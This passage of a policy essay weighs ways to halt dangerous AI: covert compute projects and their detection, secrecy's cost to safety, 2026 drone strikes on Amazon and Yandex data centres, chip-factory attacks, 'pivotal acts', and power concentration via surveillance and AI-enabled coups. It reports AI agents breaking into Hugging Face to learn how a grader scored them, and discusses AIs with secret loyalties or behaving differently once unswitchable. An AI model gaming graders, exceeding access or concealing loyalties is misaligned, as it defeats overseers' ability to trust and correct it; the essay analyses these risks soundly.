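Another estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its proposal, Plan A, relies on an agreement between the United States and China. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The estimate assumes a competent attempt that starts a year before the agreement. The median is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, which is more than Koopmanschap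 and Barten's upper limit because the plan expects the world to have far more chips by then.

Supporters of the plan differ over how much this matters. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan reports that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up. But *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives about a 20% risk that within ten years a covert project would overtake the legal ones or be on course to do so. That is a large remaining risk for a plan with such extensive checks, though the co-author worries more about the agreement breaking down.

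Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI needs, so it is unclear whether these projects would be large enough to be dangerous. In Parshall's example, a training run of 10^27 operations would take two years with about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, or about five months with 100,000 H100s. Satellites could probably reveal a separate 32-megawatt site, and only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to mask one, so inspectors could visit them all.

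Scher and colleagues would set the limit a thousand times lower, banning training runs above 10^24 operations. By the same arithmetic, 20 H100s could exceed that limit in two years. Some small violations would probably go unnoticed, but the limit is low enough that many would be far from producing a superintelligence.

### How long before somebody finds it?

Suppose a secret project has a 5% chance of discovery each month, a number invented for illustration. Its chance of staying secret is 0.95 for one month and 0.95^24, or about 29%, for 24 months, so the chance that somebody discovers it within two years is about 71%.

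If the project needs only one year, the chance of discovery falls to 46%. The time needed will shrink if developers keep finding more efficient methods. RAND researchers report that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, close to the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite. The table shows what this would mean for a project that has a fixed number of chips and would need two years if it started today.

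| When the project starts | Time it needs | Chance of discovery before it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 24 months | 71% |
| In 8 months | 12 months | 46% |
| In 16 months | 6 months | 26% |
| In 24 months | 3 months | 14% |

The project could instead use fewer chips and take the same time, which would probably lower its chance of being discovered each month. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of an agreement, such as tracking new chips and monitoring declared data centres.

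Restricting research would slow this down. If efficiency improved by only 50% a year, a project that started in two years would still need almost 11 months and have a 42% chance of being discovered. Assuming this slower rate and small improvements in hardware and spending, Parshall calculates that a later training run with better methods would overtake any run longer than about two years. If efficiency alone tripled every year, that limit would be less than one year.

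A constant 5% is also too simple, because some projects will be much better hidden than others. Suppose half of them have a 10% chance of discovery each month and the other half have none. The average in the first month is still 5%, but the chance of finding a project within two years is only 46%, and a project that has lasted that long is very probably undetectable. The Soviet biological weapons programme survived for more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect. If the chance of exposure had been 5% every month, the odds of lasting that long would have been less than one in 5,000.

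Other governments also have to discover a project early enough to act. If they need six months to confirm the evidence and agree on a response, they must find a two-year project within its first 18 months. They have a 60% chance of doing so. A six-month project would finish before they could act, even if they found it on the first day.

### What secrecy does to safety

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers investigated for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes how the investigation changed the account of the incident by showing that the break-in was part of a much larger effort by the agents to find out how an automated grader would judge their work.

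OpenAI had the right to remove parts of the investigators' report, although the investigators said it had cut nothing important to their conclusions. A secret project could not invite outside investigators. Its staff would have to investigate their own mistakes, and they might accept the first explanation that let them carry on.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government-run project have internal checks, including emergency reporting channels, formal ways to dissent and better protection for whistleblowers. But the leaders of an illegal project would have a strong reason to distrust whistleblowers, who are among the people most likely to expose it. They might see an engineer who reported an accident as a security risk. Rewards for informers would improve the chance of discovery but could also increase this distrust.

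Secrecy also keeps safety findings from people who could use them. Researchers on a hidden project can read what everyone else publishes, but they can't publish their own discoveries or ask outsiders to look for errors. The difference between secret and legal projects is smaller than it used to be, though, because leading companies have become less open. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for them to return to the openness of 2020, when OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3, and 2022, when Google published detailed research on how models improve with scale.

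The fear of hidden projects could make legal ones more secretive too, because published methods help everyone. The co-author of Plan A who wrote *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives rough estimates of this trade-off:

| Policy for legal projects | Safety-relevant information available to the public | Share of AI progress that covert projects could use |
|---|---|---|
| Publish code and methods | 90% | 38% |
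| Let isolated auditors release selected findings | 40% | 24% |
| Keep code and methods secret | 0% | 7% |

These are guesses, but the two aims do conflict. Closing off research would slow hidden projects, but it would also leave outsiders unable to check the legal ones.

A secret government project would probably also come under military or intelligence control. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) proposes a heavily secured national project tied from the start to efforts to disrupt rivals' projects. Such an organisation might protect its models from theft better than a company would. But its commanders would be under pressure to produce something useful against an enemy, and they might treat a safety delay as a military setback.

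Rivals who can't see a project may also assume the worst about it. In AI Frontiers, Arnold suggests that a government might spread false information to avoid sabotage by making its AI look less advanced. If its rivals found out, they would have little reason to believe later reassurances, even true ones. They might then cut safety testing to catch up with a project that was actually far behind theirs.

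### Smaller, slower and poorer

Supporters of suppression can accept all this and still argue that a few hidden projects are better than many open ones. A hidden project cannot sell its AI to the public, advertise for staff or buy chips freely. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the total effort going into frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls this estimate speculative, and the reduction depends on whether people expect the law to be enforced.

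A secret AI project could have much less hardware than an open one. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that an open American national project could obtain the equivalent of about 27 million H100s. A hidden project with one million would have a twenty-seventh as many. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, the hidden project would be about three years behind. If research restrictions slowed that decline to a factor of 1.5 each year, it would be about eight years behind.

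A hidden project's slow progress helps everyone else most when a safe AI already exists and its owners keep improving it. They can use the extra years to strengthen defences and look for hidden projects. Under a complete ban, a hidden project would still take longer to become dangerous, but it would not have to overtake anyone, because nobody else would be building stronger AIs.

The effect on total risk also depends on which projects give up. In the earlier example, twenty independent projects with a 2% risk each had a combined risk of about 33%. If suppression stopped seventeen of them and drove three into secrecy, where each became three times as dangerous, the combined risk would fall to about 17%. The three hidden projects would each have to become more than six times as dangerous as before to cancel the benefit.

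But with nineteen careful developers and one careless one, nearly all of the 23% combined risk came from the careless one. If the careful ones obey the ban and the careless one continues in secret, with its own risk raised from 20% to 30%, the total risk rises from 23% to 30%. This second case is a serious possibility, because developers willing to break a ban may also be more willing to ignore other people's warnings.

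## Would destroying or seizing computing power work, and for how long?

Hidden projects would have only a small share of the world's AI compute. Most of it is in large, visible data centres, and anyone who wanted to stop AI development would have to shut those down first. If the owners refused to cooperate, someone would have to destroy or seize the hardware, and the owners would try to replace it.

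### What survives an attack

A strike on a data centre can destroy the chips, the building, and the power and cooling equipment. It does not destroy published research, and most of the engineers will be somewhere else. A careful developer will also keep copies of its trained models elsewhere. The factories that made the chips can make more, so a developer that lost every chip could resume where it stopped once it had new ones.

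Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it, so the owners of a dangerous model could lose most of their chips and still use it. Destroying computing power is therefore more useful before such a model is trained than afterward.

Drones can destroy a data centre from a distance, but seizing one takes police or soldiers on site. A government can do this at home, but abroad it would need the host government's consent or an invasion. Seizure causes less damage and a later government could reverse it, although whoever holds the chips in the meantime gains a lot of power.

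### The attacks on Amazon

Two attacks in 2026 showed how companies recover. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf began on 1 March. According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), Amazon said that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The sites lost power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

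Services that depended on these sites failed. *Banking app outages hit customers* (O'Donnell, 2026) lists the banks ADCB and Emirates NBD, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, and Careem, a taxi and delivery app.

Amazon divides each region's data centres into "availability zones" with separate power supplies, so that a fire or flood in one leaves the others running. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what Amazon had designed its services to withstand. Iran attacked Bahrain again in July, so the March strike may not have caused all the damage.

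In September Amazon announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or in only one of its three Emirati zones. But most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon was still replacing equipment and gave no date for reopening. The company could easily afford the loss, since it planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure.

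The strikes also affected plans for new data centres. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that insurance costs were rising sharply and that some insurers were refusing to cover certain risks. By September the Emirates were considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

### The attacks on Yandex

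In the autumn, Russia and Ukraine began hitting each other's data centres. Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026) reports that from late September Russian forces damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies in Ukraine. Between 8 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centres owned by Yandex, a Russian company that runs a search engine, a taxi service, email and a payment system. Two shut down completely, and the third lost several modules.

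Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that some users could not get at their money in Yandex Pay, and one said this left them unable to buy food. Services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar and the website of St Petersburg's airport also had problems. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) adds that two Russian government systems, which oversee veterinary work and trace pesticides, went into emergency mode.

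Yandex recovered faster than Amazon's Gulf sites. Search, maps and taxis began to return within days, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). On 29 October the Russian business daily Vedomosti reported that the key functions of every service were working again.

Yandex permanently lost 2.84% of the data that customers kept in its cloud, perhaps 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had used the company's backup tools lost nothing. An AI developer would be foolish not to back up its models, so a similar loss would probably not set it back very far.

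Replacing the equipment was slower, and an industry source expected deliveries to take up to six months. Meanwhile, Yandex arranged for competitors to take over some customers' services. Other Russian operators bought anti-drone defences, and the news site SecurityLab reported that the digital ministry was preparing reserve servers.

### Did the strikes slow AI?

Neither Iran nor Ukraine was trying to stop advanced AI. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. President Zelensky said Russia had been hitting Ukraine's data centres, and added, "We hit back."

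The strikes could still have slowed Russian AI, because the three Yandex sites housed the supercomputers that the company uses to train its models. Euronews took this view in its headline, *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, also expected a setback, because the machines use American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. He thought the effect on the global AI race would be minimal, since Russia is so far behind.

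Ten days after Martin's article, Yandex said that all three supercomputers had survived. It had moved them to safer places and planned to train models on them again, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has an interest in playing down the damage. The machines were also not yet back online, so the attack probably interrupted some training. If the statement is true, drones shut down whole data centres but left the most important AI hardware intact.

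The attacks show how easily drones can close a data centre, but they are weak evidence of what a deliberate campaign against AI could achieve. A state that wanted to stop AI would have aimed at the supercomputers, and might have struck again while Yandex was moving them. The attacks are better evidence that striking data centres can provoke retaliation. Ukraine said it was answering Russian strikes on data centres, and the United States attacked an Iranian data centre after Iran's strikes in the Gulf. But all these countries were already fighting, so it is unclear whether a strike in peacetime would bring the same response.

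### Why chip factories matter more

Companies add compute so quickly that they could soon replace even a huge loss. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and would normally double its total every year, and an attack destroys 90 units. These numbers are invented. In the third column of the table, the country still installs as many new chips each year as it had planned. In the fourth, the attack also shuts down the factories that supply the country. They stay closed for two years, then restart at 100 units a year.

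| Years after the attack | No attack | 90% of chips destroyed | 90% of chips destroyed and factories closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 10 |
| 2 | 400 | 310 | 10 |
| 3 | 800 | 710 | 110 |

After three years, the country that lost only chips is about two months behind where it would have been, while the country that also lost its supply of new chips is almost three years behind.

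Better methods would shorten both delays. If efficiency kept tripling every year, then after two years the 10 surviving units could do as much as 90 units could at the time of the attack. Efficiency would probably grow more slowly than that, because researchers need compute to find better methods and would have lost most of theirs.

A more detailed model of strikes on American and Chinese compute, published online in 2026, gives similar results. It combines forecasts of chip production with data on known computing clusters to estimate how long different attacks would delay superintelligence. In the model, destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's existing compute made little difference. Destroying the leading chip factories gave a peak delay almost ten times as long, and would also require hitting fewer targets, since there are fewer than a dozen of these factories.

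However, an attack on the factories would achieve the most while AI is still fairly weak, because the country has yet to buy most of the chips it will need. By the time there is clear evidence of danger, many of those chips will already be in data centres, and an attacker would have to strike dozens of sites on the territory of a nuclear power.

The target could also make better use of its remaining compute. In the model, the government gives nine-tenths of the surviving compute to its leading AI company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a single attack on both data centres and factories. If the attacker hits only the factories, the leading company can end up with more compute for research than it would have had in peacetime. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan might frighten the American government into creating the concentrated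 project that China feared.

Destroying data centres and factories, and then 90% of all new compute every month, caused the longest delays. Even so, no attack delayed superintelligence by more than three years if it was made in the last year before superintelligence would have arrived.

The model may underestimate the delay, because it assumes that the target keeps paying for new data centres no matter how often they are bombed. Private investors would be more cautious, as the insurance market in the Gulf suggests. The model also leaves out attacks on engineers or power stations. But it assumes that the strikes don't miss and that the war doesn't spread, both of which favour the attacker.

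### From one act to permanent enforcement

Controlling chip production would prevent people from replacing destroyed or seized chips. An attack on data centres might take one night, but somebody would have to control the factories, and stop anyone from building new ones, for as long as new AI projects remained dangerous.

So "burn all GPUs" could not be a single act. One critic of the idea asks what would stop people from making new GPUs the next day. The critic's answer is that the AI would have to go on suppressing them, and that people who had never heard why they couldn't have computers would rebel. (Yudkowsky might reply that the AI's owners could explain themselves afterwards, but they would be explaining it to people whose property they had just destroyed.)

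The same critic suggests that an aligned superintelligence should show people what it could do, harm nobody, and then switch itself off so they could decide whether to regulate AI. This would be far less violent and might produce the agreement a ban needs. But it would also prove to every government that such an AI was possible and extremely powerful, and some might respond by trying harder to build one.

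### If each strike gains half as much

An attacker without control of chip production would have to keep striking. Each strike would probably achieve less than the last, because the owners would spread their chips over more sites, put some underground and buy air defences. Russian data centre operators began improving their defences within days of the first attack on Yandex.

Suppose the first strike gains 12 months and each later one gains half as much as the last. The total is

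12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + …

The total time gained after n strikes is 24 × (1 − 0.5^n) months. Four strikes gain 22.5 months, and further strikes never bring the total above 24.

The limit depends heavily on how quickly the target adapts. If each strike gained 80% as much time as the last, the limit would be 60 months. If strikes never became less effective, there would be no limit, but the attacks would have to go on forever.

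Later strikes may gain less time without carrying less risk. If every strike had a 5% chance of starting a major war, the first would gain a year, while the fourth would gain only about six weeks. The risk could also rise, since a government that tolerated the first attack might not tolerate the fourth. The first strike is therefore a poor basis for judging a whole campaign, but people use it that way when they note that CNN's "sitting ducks" are easy to hit.

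### What the time would have to achieve

Delaying a dangerous AI makes it safer only if something else changes before it arrives. Researchers might find an alignment method that later developers would be willing to use. Engineers might build defences that work against a rogue AI. Governments might agree on limits and inspections, which would make further strikes unnecessary.

Each of these takes time, and a delay that is too short may achieve nothing. Suppose researchers need an extra 18 months to finish a method that would cut the risk from later developers from 30% to 10%. In the example above, one strike would gain 12 months and leave the risk at 30%. Two strikes would gain exactly 18 months. But if the strikes also destroyed half the researchers' compute and halved their speed, the researchers would need 36 months, more than any number of strikes could gain. Burning every GPU in the world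 would be the worst case of this problem, because safety researchers use the same chips as everyone else.

A short delay is most useful to a developer that already has an aligned AI and can keep it running. If that AI does ten months' worth of safety research every month, a one-year delay allows ten years' worth. This is the best argument for a single strike by the first successful developer, but it depends on the other developers accepting safety research from someone who has just attacked them.

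According to the paper that presents the strike model, time gained by force would be hard to use well. A country that had just lost its data centres would probably move its remaining AI work into hardened sites, put the armed forces in charge, and look for a weapon that could prevent another attack. Its leaders would have more reason to hurry and less reason to trust inspectors. The delay could then end with a more reckless project than the one the attacker had stopped. Iraq's secret nuclear programme after Osirak is a worrying precedent, although Syria did not rebuild its reactor.

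Time could run short even if every competing project were permanently shut down. Another writer imagines an AI that does this, and argues that its owners may still feel pressure within their own project to decide quickly what a more powerful successor should aim for. They may then choose something with a flaw that nobody has noticed. This could happen if, for example, the owners disagreed and each faction feared that another would decide first. The writer concludes that research on what a successor should aim for needs to begin now, before anyone has shut down the competition.

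### Hitting the wrong things

The same data centre can train AI in one hall and process card payments in another. Martin notes that two of the Yandex sites did both. CNN quotes the policy researcher Andrew Reddie, who says that data centres don't carry a sticker reading "Military data here!" Data centres used to develop superintelligence wouldn't be labelled either.

The most serious medical effect reported from Russia was the trouble with blood sugar monitoring, and there were no reports of hospitals closing. But hospitals in many countries keep records in commercial clouds, and a much larger attack could leave doctors without those records. Amazon's customers recovered because its data centres in other regions were undamaged, and Yandex's customers could switch to its competitors. After an attack on data centres everywhere, there might be nowhere to restore the backups.

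Destroying only GPUs would spare the ordinary processors that handle most payments. It would still do some harm, because medical scanners and many other machines contain GPUs. To spare those machines too, an attacker would need to know what millions of chips were doing.

### The AI that would have to do it

Iran and Ukraine closed a few data centres without needing advanced AI. People who propose a pivotal act want AI to do what drones cannot, such as reaching every country at once, finding hidden chips and stopping anyone from replacing them.

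Such an AI would already need to be very well aligned. It would have to tell a training cluster from a hospital's computers at sites it had never seen, where the owners were trying to deceive it. If it attacked 100,000 sites and was wrong about one in a thousand, it would hit 100 by mistake. It would also have to avoid killing people who got in its way, stop when its owners told it to, and later give up the access it had gained.

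An AI that can defeat all armies' attempts to protect their computers has most of what it needs to take over the world, which is a worse danger than small mistakes. Nobody else could correct it, so people's safety would depend entirely on its goals and those of its owners.

Developers could not properly test an AI built to destroy or seize computing power. They could try it on simulated networks or their own hardware, but the first full test would be the real operation. An AI that behaved well while people could still switch it off might behave differently once they couldn't. An AI trained to respect the law and other people's property should also refuse the task. Its developers would have to train it to make an exception for this task and ensure that it never made any others.

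Yudkowsky accepts much of this, but it weakens the case for the act. Suppose that later developers pose a 33% risk, and that giving an AI this power adds a 10% chance that it turns against everyone. If the act removed all the risk from later developers, the total risk would fall from 33% to 10%. If it only delayed them briefly, cutting their risk to 28%, the total would be about 35%, slightly worse than doing nothing.

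A less capable AI could do part of the work with less danger. It could search satellite images and shipping records for hidden data centres. Its errors would matter less, because people could check each target before acting. But governments would then have to decide whether to strike, and accept the risk of war themselves.

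## Would whoever stopped everyone else become a danger to the rest?

Suppose an AI shut down every rival project without a mistake and obeyed its owners throughout. Everyone else's safety would then depend on the owners. They might be decent people who only wanted to prevent a disaster, but if they weren't, or if they changed their minds later, nobody could do much to stop them.

### From stopping rivals to ruling them

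*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". Stopping every rival would take enormous power in this sense, because whoever tried it would have to overcome the armies and police that protect data centres, watch the whole world for hidden projects, and control the supply of chips, which banks, hospitals and armed forces also need.

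The abilities needed to stop other AI developers all have other uses. A government that can shut down another country's data centres can threaten to do so in a trade dispute. People who can find a hidden training run anywhere in the world can probably find dissidents and military secrets too.

A company that had stopped its rivals could get its way in a country without governing it, because the country's leaders would know what might happen to them if they refused. The company might have no wish to collect taxes or run courts.

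Nobody has anything like this much power today. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

### Who would have the right to do it?

People accept a lot of power over themselves if they think whoever holds it has a right to it. Philosophers disagree about what gives a government this right, which they call legitimacy, but some of its usual features are fairly easy to check. Did the people who have to obey agree to the arrangement, at least through their representatives? Does the holder have to answer to somebody independent who can punish abuses? Can people challenge the holder's decisions and remove the holder peacefully?

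The table applies these tests to three possible holders, each of which has just seized the world's compute.

| Holder | Consent | Accountability | Challenge and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | At most its owners and directors | Its board, and courts that can still enforce their rulings | The board could dismiss the chief executive, but outsiders could not |
| A democratic state | Its own voters, if it told them | Its own courts and legislature | Its voters could replace the government, but foreigners could not |
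| A coalition of states | The member governments, but not the hold-outs | The members could check each other if they shared control | Depends on whether members could leave or switch the system off |

A company would be the most dangerous candidate. *AGI and World Government*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, points out that company boards were not designed to govern political power and have not been tested at it. By default, a private AGI would obey either the chief executive, which would probably mean autocracy, or the company's governing bodies, which the chief executive might outwit or win over. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but he was back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Forethought therefore weakly favours a project led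 by a government.

A democratic state would still lack the consent of most of the people affected. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out almost everyone. A coalition with China would include about a fifth of humanity, but the Chinese government's consent is not the same as the Chinese people's.

Firefighters can break down a door without the owner's permission, but they act under laws that existed before the fire, and the owner can take them to court afterwards. A defender of the company could argue that an emergency also justifies its acting without permission. But no one could force a company that had just defeated the world's armed forces to go to court.

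### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument that the world may need such power is philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning good, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks this is luck. Nuclear bombs, for example, need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough to make one, somebody would have blown up city after city.

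The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is the world as it is now, and it has three features:

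- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball.

| Type | How devastation happens | His example |
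|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people bring it about | Homemade nuclear bombs |
| 2a | States or other powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the enemy could not answer |
| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight harm, and the harm adds up | A much worse form of global warming |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

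He classifies a race to superintelligence as Type 2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing to somebody less careful. If anyone could train a dangerous AI at home, the situation would be closer to Type 1.

The distinction matters because the two types of danger need different remedies. Bostrom thinks that stopping all invention would be a catastrophe, although slowing particular dangerous technologies could help. Making people less destructive would not achieve much, since a very destructive weapon needs only one user. He guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. That leaves two general remedies. A Type 2a danger calls for global governance strong enough to make any state comply. A Type 1 danger calls for preventive policing that can stop almost anyone who starts to prepare an act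 of mass destruction.

To show what this policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings live and alerts an officer if it detects something suspicious. The officer can then send a drone or a police unit. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of the world's output.

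Controlling AI would not require this at first, because inspectors could watch a few thousand data centres instead of eight billion people. But if the computation needed for a dangerous AI keeps falling, the problem will shift from Type 2a towards Type 1, and inspectors would have to watch small offices and then homes. Surveillance could therefore become very intrusive even if nobody in charge had wanted that.

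### Bostrom's own warnings

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He doesn't say whether the benefits of the remedies would outweigh their harms, which he admits could be terrible. Despots could use the surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to force its way of life on everyone. If a bad ideology took hold in a world government, no other country would be left to show that people could live differently.

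He also worries that people might have to build a surveillance system before they know they need it, because building one takes years and a black ball may come with only days of warning. They could leave the system on standby, but he calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because somebody might switch it on. He suggests designing it to work only if several independent parties give permission.

The vulnerable world hypothesis provides at most half of the justification for a pivotal act, though people sometimes treat it as sufficient. Bostrom says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single superpower could impose safety on everyone else without using fully legitimate means. That is a claim about what would work, so anyone who wants a particular company or government to have this power needs a separate argument that it can be trusted. The hypothesis is also disputed. In *Vulnerable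 world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too much on governance.

### When nobody needs to obey

Most existing limits on power, like Bostrom's safeguard, require several people to agree. A president who orders illegal arrests needs police officers to carry them out, and some of them may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, that AI could remove this limit by replacing the people who might refuse. They describe three ways in which it could happen:

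- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that are loyal to the leader personally.
- Somebody inside an AI company could give its AIs a secret loyalty. The AIs would seem to serve their users, and might pass the loyalty on to the later AIs they helped to build.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning a coup.

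Stopping every other developer would create the last of these conditions and make it permanent.

A coup is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%. Real conspirators influence each other, so the gap is probably smaller, but it would still be large.

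Officials also limit power quietly, by delaying orders, leaking information and refusing to cooperate. Nagawa (2026), who describes these tactics in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that autocrats could use AI to find the officials who use them. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, recounts how China has already tried to monitor officials this way with a system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The bureaucrats objected, and they could resist because the state still needed them. Local governments began to scale the system back in 2019.

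Davidson and his co-authors propose several safeguards. Developers should train AIs to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Independent auditors should test AIs for secret loyalties, and security should be tight enough that a company's own leaders cannot tamper with the AIs. More than one organisation should have access to the most powerful systems, and armed forces should not depend on AIs that a small group controls.

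These precautions are sensible for an ordinary AI company, but they conflict with a pivotal act. An AI trained this way should also refuse to burn other countries' GPUs. And if several organisations have equally powerful AI, the first developer has not stopped its rivals.

### Could such a regime last?

Even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely survived more than a few decades. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) gives the usual reasons for their fall: resistance at home, war, and the struggle or reform that follows a dictator's death. It argues that AI might help a dictator with all three problems, though it doesn't present a permanent dictatorship as the most likely future.

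*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a regime with advanced AI could hold on to power. A regime can never be sure that its human supporters will stay loyal, but it could copy a loyal AI as often as it liked. The AI would not age, so it could keep enforcing the founder's wishes after the founder died. A world government would also have no foreign competitors to bring it down.

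Small changes in a regime's yearly risk of falling make a big difference to how long it lasts. At a risk of 3% a year, a regime has an even chance of lasting 23 years and only a 5% chance of lasting a century. If AI cuts the risk to 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting a century is about 90%. These rates are invented, but a regime that had stopped every rival would face an unusually low risk, because it would already have beaten the foreign armies that might overthrow it.

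Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is among those who worry about this. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* quotes him as writing that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there is often a limit to how inhumane those people are willing to be. He adds that "AI-enabled autocracies would not have such limits."

Scholars of authoritarian countries tend to be less sure. Truex asked Amodei's question of Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, who study Chinese censorship. Pan thought no new technology favours governments or citizens in advance, and Roberts expected a cat-and-mouse game in which people learn how the surveillance works and change what they do. Censorship can also weaken the AI used to enforce it. If people never write anything forbidden, there is little material to train an AI to recognise it, and the AI may fail in a crisis, when people suddenly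 start to speak.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues on statistical grounds that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". Suppose that ten people in a city of a million are real threats to the regime, and that its software classifies people correctly 99% of the time. The software will probably flag all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people. The police must then either ignore most of the alerts or harass thousands of citizens who had no quarrel with the government until then.

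That claim is too strong. A second, equally accurate check based on different evidence would cut the 10,000 to about 100, and with advanced AI such checks could require very few resources. A regime also doesn't need to be perfect to last for centuries.

Their evidence from Iran is more interesting. The government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but women went on breaking it. In January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. The regime survived because armed men were willing to kill protesters, perhaps more than thirty thousand, and not because of the cameras. But the case also supports Amodei's fear, since a government with armed robots would not depend on men being willing to shoot.

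Another weakness, according to Gunitsky, is that a dictator who replaces officials with AI comes to depend on the few engineers who maintain it, and cannot tell whether they are doing their jobs properly. He and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who came to choose emperors. During a revolt, they could delay a warning by a few hours and let the ruler fall. This is a real limit as long as AI needs such engineers, but a prominent researcher told Gunitsky that it soon won't need them.

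*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they will face AIs they cannot control and large numbers of people who have lost their jobs. This is little reassurance, because an AI that escaped a dictator's control would endanger everyone else too.

Nearly all this evidence comes from regimes that have present-day AI, foreign enemies and millions of human employees. A holder that had stopped every rival would have much better AI and might have neither foreign enemies nor millions of human employees, so its rule would probably be harder to reverse than any of these cases suggest. Starting from a democracy would offer little protection. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that features that help authoritarian rule, such as huge central databases and weak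 oversight, also appear in democracies.

### Acting once and then stopping

Defenders of a pivotal act can object that stopping other developers doesn't require ruling anyone. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor without trying to govern the country, and an AI could likewise destroy the dangerous projects, leave every government in place and then switch itself off.

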